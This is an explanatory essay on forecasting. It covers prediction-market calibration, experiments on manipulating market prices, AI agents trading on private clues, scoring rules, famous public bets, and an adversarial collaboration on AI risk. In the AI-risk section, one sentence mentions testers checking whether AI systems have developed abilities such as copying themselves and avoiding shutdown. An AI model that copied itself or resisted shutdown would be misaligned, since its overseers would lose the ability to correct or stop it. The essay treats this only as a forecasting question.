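If b is 1, prices are accurate. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, and if it is below 1, they are too far from it. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before settlement, b is 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%. The next table applies the same calculation to other contracts priced at 70 cents. It leaves out a separate adjustment for events happening more or less often overall than their prices imply.

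| Subject | Last hour before settlement | Two days to a week before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |

Sports prices are close to accurate in the week before the event, but less so earlier. Weather prices are too extreme shortly before settlement, perhaps because traders overreact to forecasts. Political prices on Polymarket are too close to 50 cents.

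The cost of waiting may explain part of the error in distant contracts, but it can't explain an error of 13 points a few days before settlement. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* suggests that strong convictions on both sides may keep political prices near the middle, but couldn't test this. Large trades don't seem to reduce the error. On Kalshi, prices in political trades of more than 100 contracts were more compressed toward the middle than those in single-contract trades, though this difference wasn't reliable on Polymarket.

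On this record, someone who gave a 70-cent political favourite an 80% chance in the week before settlement was, on average, closer to the truth than the price was. So a forecaster who disagrees with a large market isn't necessarily wrong.

The dataset contains 353 million trades, but the estimates are less precise than that number suggests because thousands of trades can depend on the same election. Grouping trades by event makes the standard errors about 50 times as large as they would be if every trade were independent. With these larger errors, about half of the variation in b across kinds of contract and trade looks like noise, but the political pattern remains.

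### Errors that other traders leave in place

In theory, a wrong price should attract people who profit by correcting it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this by deliberately making prices wrong in markets on Manifold, a site where people trade using a play currency that, at the time, they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 points, in another they bought "no" until it fell by 5, and in the third they made no trades. Because the assignment was random, their trades contained no information about the events.

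The purchases opened a 10-point gap between the two groups of markets. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

Other traders might not close such a gap, for at least two reasons. Cautious traders with limited money may stop trading before they have fully corrected the price. In a simulation with 11 such traders, the price returned only about 40% of the way. Traders may also treat the new price as evidence, as fractional Kelly bettors do. They can't tell a random purchase from an informed one, so they may help preserve the error.

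Prices recovered more in busier markets. A week after the purchase, the gap was 4.9 points in markets with more trading the day before it and 8.1 points in quieter ones. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, and prices again recovered only partly over six days.

These markets were small, averaging 27 traders in the main experiment. A large exchange has more people looking for mistakes, but undoing a purchase there also costs more. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that a rich trader with a biased belief could move the price for a while, and for longer when other traders followed the price.

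One Polymarket trader reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Trump during the 2024 campaign. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the price gap between Polymarket and Kalshi came from this trader's purchases. If the purchases did raise Polymarket's price, Trump's win made their effect look like better forecasting.

A price move towards someone's belief is therefore weaker evidence for that belief than it appears. If Alice buys at 50 cents and the price is 54 a month later, her own purchase may have caused the rise.

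An error can also last because the people who notice the market don't have the information to correct it. Manifold users often create markets about their own futures, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 of these markets in *Crowds Believe in You*. The final prices implied that 49.4% of the answers would be "yes", but only 45.0% were. For events outside the users' own lives, the figures were 42.8% and 41.9%. When the final price of a personal question was between 20 and 80 cents, it was too high by 9.4 points on average.

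Nearly all of these markets opened at 50 cents. On the first day, other traders lowered the price of outside events by 4.5 points on average, but the price of people's goals by only 0.8 points. When a question named something the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse, traders lowered the price by 6.4 points, and these contracts weren't overpriced.

Orders from the people the questions were about accounted for 38% of the price's eventual movement towards the right answer, often on the last day. In markets on outside events, orders from the people who had asked the question accounted for 9%.

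When Chen and colleagues used the errors in earlier prices to correct later ones for this bias, the forecasts improved by only 1.5%. The larger problem was that prices didn't distinguish the goals people would reach from the ones they wouldn't. A price of 45 cents on every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't have helped tell them apart.

### A market where the right answer is known

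With real events, nobody knows what the price should have been. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) avoided this problem by giving three AI traders private clues that together revealed whether a contract would pay. The traders took turns, so each could learn from how the others moved the price.

In the easiest version, the contract pays if at least two of three facts are true, and each trader knows one of the facts. In the hardest, it pays if exactly two are true, and each trader knows two of them. All three facts are in fact true, so the hardest contract is worthless, but working this out takes several steps:

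- The first trader doesn't know fact A. She sees that B and C are true, gives the contract a 50% chance and leaves the price at 50 cents. This tells the others that B and C aren't both false, since she would then have known that the contract was worthless.
- The second trader doesn't know fact B. He sees that A and C are true and also leaves the price at 50 cents.
- The third trader doesn't know fact C. If it were false, the second trader would have realised that B must be true, because B and C can't both be false. He would then have known that exactly two facts were true and raised the price to $1. He didn't, so C must be true, and the third trader should sell until the price is close to zero.

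Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight AI models in the first part of the study, which began in January 2026. The median price of the correct side was close to $1 in the two easier versions, 73 cents in the third, and 50 cents in the hardest. Longer trading and public comments made no significant difference.

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These stronger models found the right answer more often in the three easier versions, but not in the hardest. In the hardest version, fewer markets closed at a price that strongly favored the wrong answer, and more closed near 50 cents.

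Anyone who saw a price of 50 cents would probably think the evidence was evenly balanced, although the traders together had enough information to be certain. People have similar trouble with such puzzles and rarely get beyond two steps of reasoning about what others know. Real markets may seldom require this kind of deduction, so the experiment doesn't show how often they fail in this way. But it shows that a price can leave out information even when every trader's clues are accurate.

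### One belief and many questions

Prices on many questions can show how well a method works. Suppose 1,000 independent contracts trade at 70 cents a day before settlement. If 70% of the events happen, the market's true rate for contracts at that price is probably within 3 points of 70%. If the 1,000 contracts depend on only 50 events, the margin is about 13 points. The result applies only to similar contracts, since a good record on sports a day before the game is a poor guide to accuracy on an election next year.

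A market's calibration record can't show whether one person is right about one question. Half of the events priced at 60 cents might have a 75% chance and the other half a 45% chance, and the market would still be perfectly calibrated. If Alice gives one of them a 70% chance, she may have noticed something that puts it in the first half. But a good record still gives her reason to ask what she knows that the other traders don't, because without an answer, her best estimate is probably close to 60%.

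The result will be weak evidence of who is right. If the event happens, that favours Alice's forecast over the price by 7 to 6, and if it doesn't, that favours the price by 4 to 3.

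## How well does the comparison fit disagreements between forecasters?

Many forecasters disagree without buying or selling anything. They state probabilities, wait for the outcome and compare their Brier scores. The difference between two forecasters' scores equals the profit on a bet between them, but other parts of the comparison with trading fit less well.

### The score gap as a bet

Suppose Alice gives an event the probability p₁ and Bob gives it a lower probability, p₂. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so Alice's advantage is Bob's score minus hers:

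(p₂ − x)² − (p₁ − x)²

= 2x(p₁ − p₂) − (p₁² − p₂²)

= 2(p₁ − p₂) × (x − (p₁ + p₂)/2).

The last line is the profit from buying 2(p₁ − p₂) binary contracts at the midpoint of the two forecasts. Alice is long and Bob is short.

If Alice says 80% and Bob says 60%, she is long 0.4 contracts at 70 cents. If the event happens, she makes 0.4 × 0.30, or 12 cents, and her score is 0.04 to his 0.16, a gap of 0.12. If it doesn't happen, she loses 0.4 × 0.70, or 28 cents, and her score is 0.64 to his 0.36, a gap of 0.28.

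At the midpoint between their probabilities, each forecaster expects to make 4 cents. According to *Fair betting odds and Prediction Market prices*, Dan Reeves, who ran a system for settling disagreements by wager, argued that this equality makes the midpoint the fair price. But a fair price isn't always a good combined forecast. A common way to combine two forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds. For forecasts of 99% and 50%, this gives about 91%, while the midpoint is 74.5%.

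The midpoint is also the only price at which the more accurate of the two always gains on average. At that price, Alice gains on average if the true probability is above 70%, which is when her forecast is closer than Bob's. If she could buy at Bob's 60 cents, she would also gain on average at a true probability of 65%, even though Bob's forecast would be closer. The betting rule from Gu and colleagues can reward a less accurate forecaster in the same way, because it involves buying at the market's price.

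Scored forecasters can't choose their stakes. An 80% against a 60% is always a bet of 0.4 contracts, however sure Alice is of her reasoning and however rich she is. Nor does she gain by exaggerating, if what she wants is the best average score, because the Brier score rewards her most for stating what she believes. (A prize for first place alone can change this, since someone in tenth place may need a lucky long shot.)

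When there are more than two forecasters, every pair is scored as if the two had made a bet. Luck matters as much as it does in trading. MacKay calculates that if two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 points, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson used this connection to design a way of running a market, called a market scoring rule. The market has one public forecast, which anyone can change. Whoever changes it agrees to pay the score of the previous forecast and receives the score of the new one (Hanson 2007, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*).

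Here is an example that uses the Brier score, with $100 for each point of improvement. The forecast starts at 50%.

| Change to the forecast | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice raises it from 50% to 70% | +$16 | −$24 |
| Bob lowers it from 70% to 60% | −$7 | +$13 |
| Carol raises it from 60% to 80% | +$12 | −$28 |
| Total | +$21 | −$39 |

Alice's change has the same payoff as buying 40 contracts at 60 cents, the midpoint between the old forecast and hers. A sponsor takes the other side of each change, so she doesn't need to find a seller.

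The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last ones. In this example, the sponsor loses at most $25, which happens if the final forecast is completely right. If the final forecast is worse than the first, the forecasters pay the sponsor.

The no-trade theorem does not rule out trade in a subsidized market, because people who share a prior can all expect to profit when a sponsor pays for their information.

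If Carol cares only about her average profit, she moves the forecast all the way to her own belief. The final forecast then reflects what Alice and Bob knew only if Carol took their forecasts into account. If she dislikes risk, she will stop partway. Hanson expects people to keep changing the forecast until nobody wants to take on more risk without new information.

Hanson prefers a logarithmic score to the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday doesn't change the forecast for Monday. He proves that no other scoring rule has this property when there are at least three possible outcomes.

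### Is the trading necessary?

If scoring and betting are similar, a group of scored forecasters might do as well as a market. The best evidence on this comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a forecasting tournament a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015, with questions mostly about world politics.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports on two seasons in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Researchers randomly assigned them either to a market or to a prediction poll, where people state probabilities and receive Brier scores. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll. But polls of forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and corrected the average for being too cautious. The polls' advantage was largest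 early in long-running questions.

That market was an ordinary exchange where people traded with each other. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the tournament's last season to compare team polls with a market that ran on Hanson's logarithmic rule. That kind of market had outperformed the ordinary exchange a season earlier. The paper also separates out an elite group, mostly people who had finished in the top 2% in earlier seasons. The table gives the average Brier scores on 136 questions. These scores count the errors on every outcome, so for a yes-or-no question they are twice what the scoring method used above would give.

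| | Larger, ordinary crowd | Small, elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The polls were slightly better in both columns, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Who made the forecasts mattered much more. The elite crowds scored about 21% better than the others, though they were less than a third of the size. Even a plain average of the elite forecasts beat the fully weighted average of the ordinary ones.

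Top traders from earlier seasons did about as well as the top poll forecasters when both groups later forecast in polls. So high profits did identify good forecasters, at least in a market that ran for months on play money.

The weighting may explain why the polls worked without trading. In the ordinary team polls, the most accurate forecaster got about 16 times the weight of the typical one, which shifts influence to accurate forecasters much faster than market selection does.

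In the tournament's third season, 535 traders also had to state their probability before each order. On 113 questions, a weighted average of these probabilities scored 0.210 and the market prices scored 0.227. This gap could also be luck, but the average of the two was reliably better than the prices alone. The stated probabilities apparently contained information that was missing from the prices.

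Everyone in these experiments traded for play money and a place on a leaderboard, so real stakes might have made the markets better. The evidence on real stakes is weaker. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by the project's elite forecasters, compared them with Polymarket's prices before 25 central bank meetings. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by the company's data scientist Karvetski, reports that the forecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126. The company has an interest in the result, and the meetings were in related economies, so they provide few independent tests.

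Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) ran a laboratory experiment in which each person knew only part of what determined an asset's value. Prices from continuous trading were clearly more accurate than the mean or median of people's estimates. This makes sense, because averaging is a poor way to combine estimates when each person has different information.

Forecasters may also rely on the market they are supposed to compete with. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI and human forecasters, shows its entrants market prices for some questions. According to *The copier line*, no entrant has demonstrably beaten the price it was shown, and most have done worse.

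Scoring people, keeping their records and weighting their forecasts seems to produce most of a market's accuracy without any trading. A market is probably most useful when the relevant knowledge is scattered among people nobody could have picked out beforehand.

### Simon against Ehrlich

Public wagers are closer to the popular idea of a bet, in which two people with opposing views agree on terms and the loser pays. The most famous began in 1980. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, expected population growth to make resources scarcer. The economist Julian Simon thought people would find new supplies and substitutes, and offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper.

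Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and took $200 worth of each at the prices of September 29, 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less.

Ehrlich was therefore long $1,000 of metal and Simon was short, with no limit on his losses.

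The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the prices of all five metals fell after adjusting for inflation. The basket lost about 58% of its real value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990.

The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich settled what happened to the price of five metals between two dates, but it was much weaker evidence about whether population growth makes resources scarce. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most other decades since 1900. Simon was partly lucky with the starting date, because 1980 came at the end of a decade of rising commodity prices. These results don't prove Ehrlich right either, since metal prices also depend on wars, recessions and cartels.

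Ehrlich didn't change his mind. He compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. Simon offered to bet again for more money, and Ehrlich declined. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. By then they seem to have disagreed more about which trends mattered than about what would happen to any given trend.

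### Buffett against the hedge funds

The investor Warren Buffett bet that a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would do better over ten years than a selection of hedge funds, after fees. Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners took the other side and picked five funds of funds, each of which invested in many hedge funds. The bet ran from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017, and the loser's stake would go to the winner's charity.

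Buffett fell behind in the first year of the bet, 2008, when the index fund lost 37% and the five funds lost about 24% on average. But by the end of 2017 the index fund had gained 125.8%, while the best of the five had gained 87.7% and the worst 2.8%. The two sides had invested their stakes during the bet, and the charity Girls Inc. of Omaha received the proceeds, about $2.2 million.

Unusually for a public bet, both sides had stated probabilities. Buffett gave himself a 60% chance of winning, while Protégé gave itself 85%, leaving him 15%. Buffett won, so the result favours his forecast by 60 to 15, or 4 to 1. That ratio is large for a single event only because Protégé had been so confident.

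The result of Buffett's bet was strong evidence about those five funds, all of which lost to the index, but weaker evidence about hedge funds in general. Many hedge funds hold fewer shares than an index fund does, so they tend to fall behind when the stock market does very well, as it did after 2008. Buffett's main argument was about their high fees, which would reduce returns in any decade.

Seides conceded several months early. He moved some way towards Buffett by accepting that fees matter, but he put much of the loss down to the unusual strength of the S&P 500. He still guessed that hedge funds would have a better than even chance of winning if the bet ran for another ten years.

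Neither loser was unreasonable to keep most of his view, since only one result had gone against him. But if each side can explain away a loss that easily, the bet was not a good test of the larger argument.

### Disagreements that no bet can settle

Simon and Ehrlich found something they could measure, but many disagreements are too vague for that. Suppose Alice says there is a 90% chance that AI will "transform work" by 2035, and Bob says 20%. To bet on it, they write a contract that defines this as a fall of five percentage points in the share of adults with jobs. Alice now says 30% and Bob says 15%. Most of their disagreement was about what counts as a transformation, and a bet on the contract would do little to resolve that.

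Some questions are precise but never resolve. If Alice thinks a law would reduce crime and the law never passes, traders in a contract on crime under that law can only get their money back. Other questions resolve too late for anyone to collect.

A bet on the end of civilisation fails because the winner can't spend the money. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to its owner, so its price would be close to zero even if every trader thought extinction likely. Scoring the forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because scores can only be computed if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 0% scores best.

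A bet on the end of the world can partly work if the person who doubts it will happen pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the beginning of 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he can still use the money before the world ends.

This bet is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation should accept only if they think the chance of the world ending before repayment is due is above about 35%. If they would otherwise pay 5%, the threshold is about 6%. So the terms a person accepts reflect their need for cash as much as their beliefs. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay.

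Unlike traders, forecasters can also end their bet by agreeing. If Alice and Bob talk and both move to 70%, the bet between their scores shrinks to zero. If they had already traded a contract, one would still be long and the other short until the contract settled or one of them closed the position. Traders also have a reason to keep quiet until they have finished buying, whereas members of the Good Judgment Project's teams could share what they knew and received both team and individual scores.

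### Eight weeks of argument about AI

People who are free to agree may still disagree. In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed about the danger from AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. An adversarial collaboration is a joint project between people on opposite sides of a dispute. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its elite forecasters. The other 11 were specialists worried about AI.

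The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. One definition of collapse required the world economy to stay below $1 trillion a year for a million years, so even people who survived the collapse would not have lived long enough to settle a contract on it.

| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
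|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussion contributed little even to this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics and the concerned participants seem to have read the same evidence differently. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Laziness and misunderstanding don't seem to explain the disagreement, since the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. If they had started with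 a common prior, so much exchange should have brought them closer, as it did in Aumann's coin example.

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds, which is roughly what turning the dispute into a bet would require. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two could settle a bet on that question, but about 95% of their disagreement would remain.

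Waiting until 2100 might do little to settle the disagreement. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that will favour a forecast of 0.1% over one of 25% by only about 4 to 3.

The groups were closer on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

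This was one small project, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly. Other adversarial collaborations have moved people somewhat more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which a single probability can't represent.

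Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2047 and the median expert by 2050, assuming it happens this century. Superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts (2028 versus 2030) for when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours.

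The surveys used larger panels rather than the same 22 people, so they don't show that anyone from the 2023 project changed their mind. People with similar timelines can also still disagree about the danger. In 2023 the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100.
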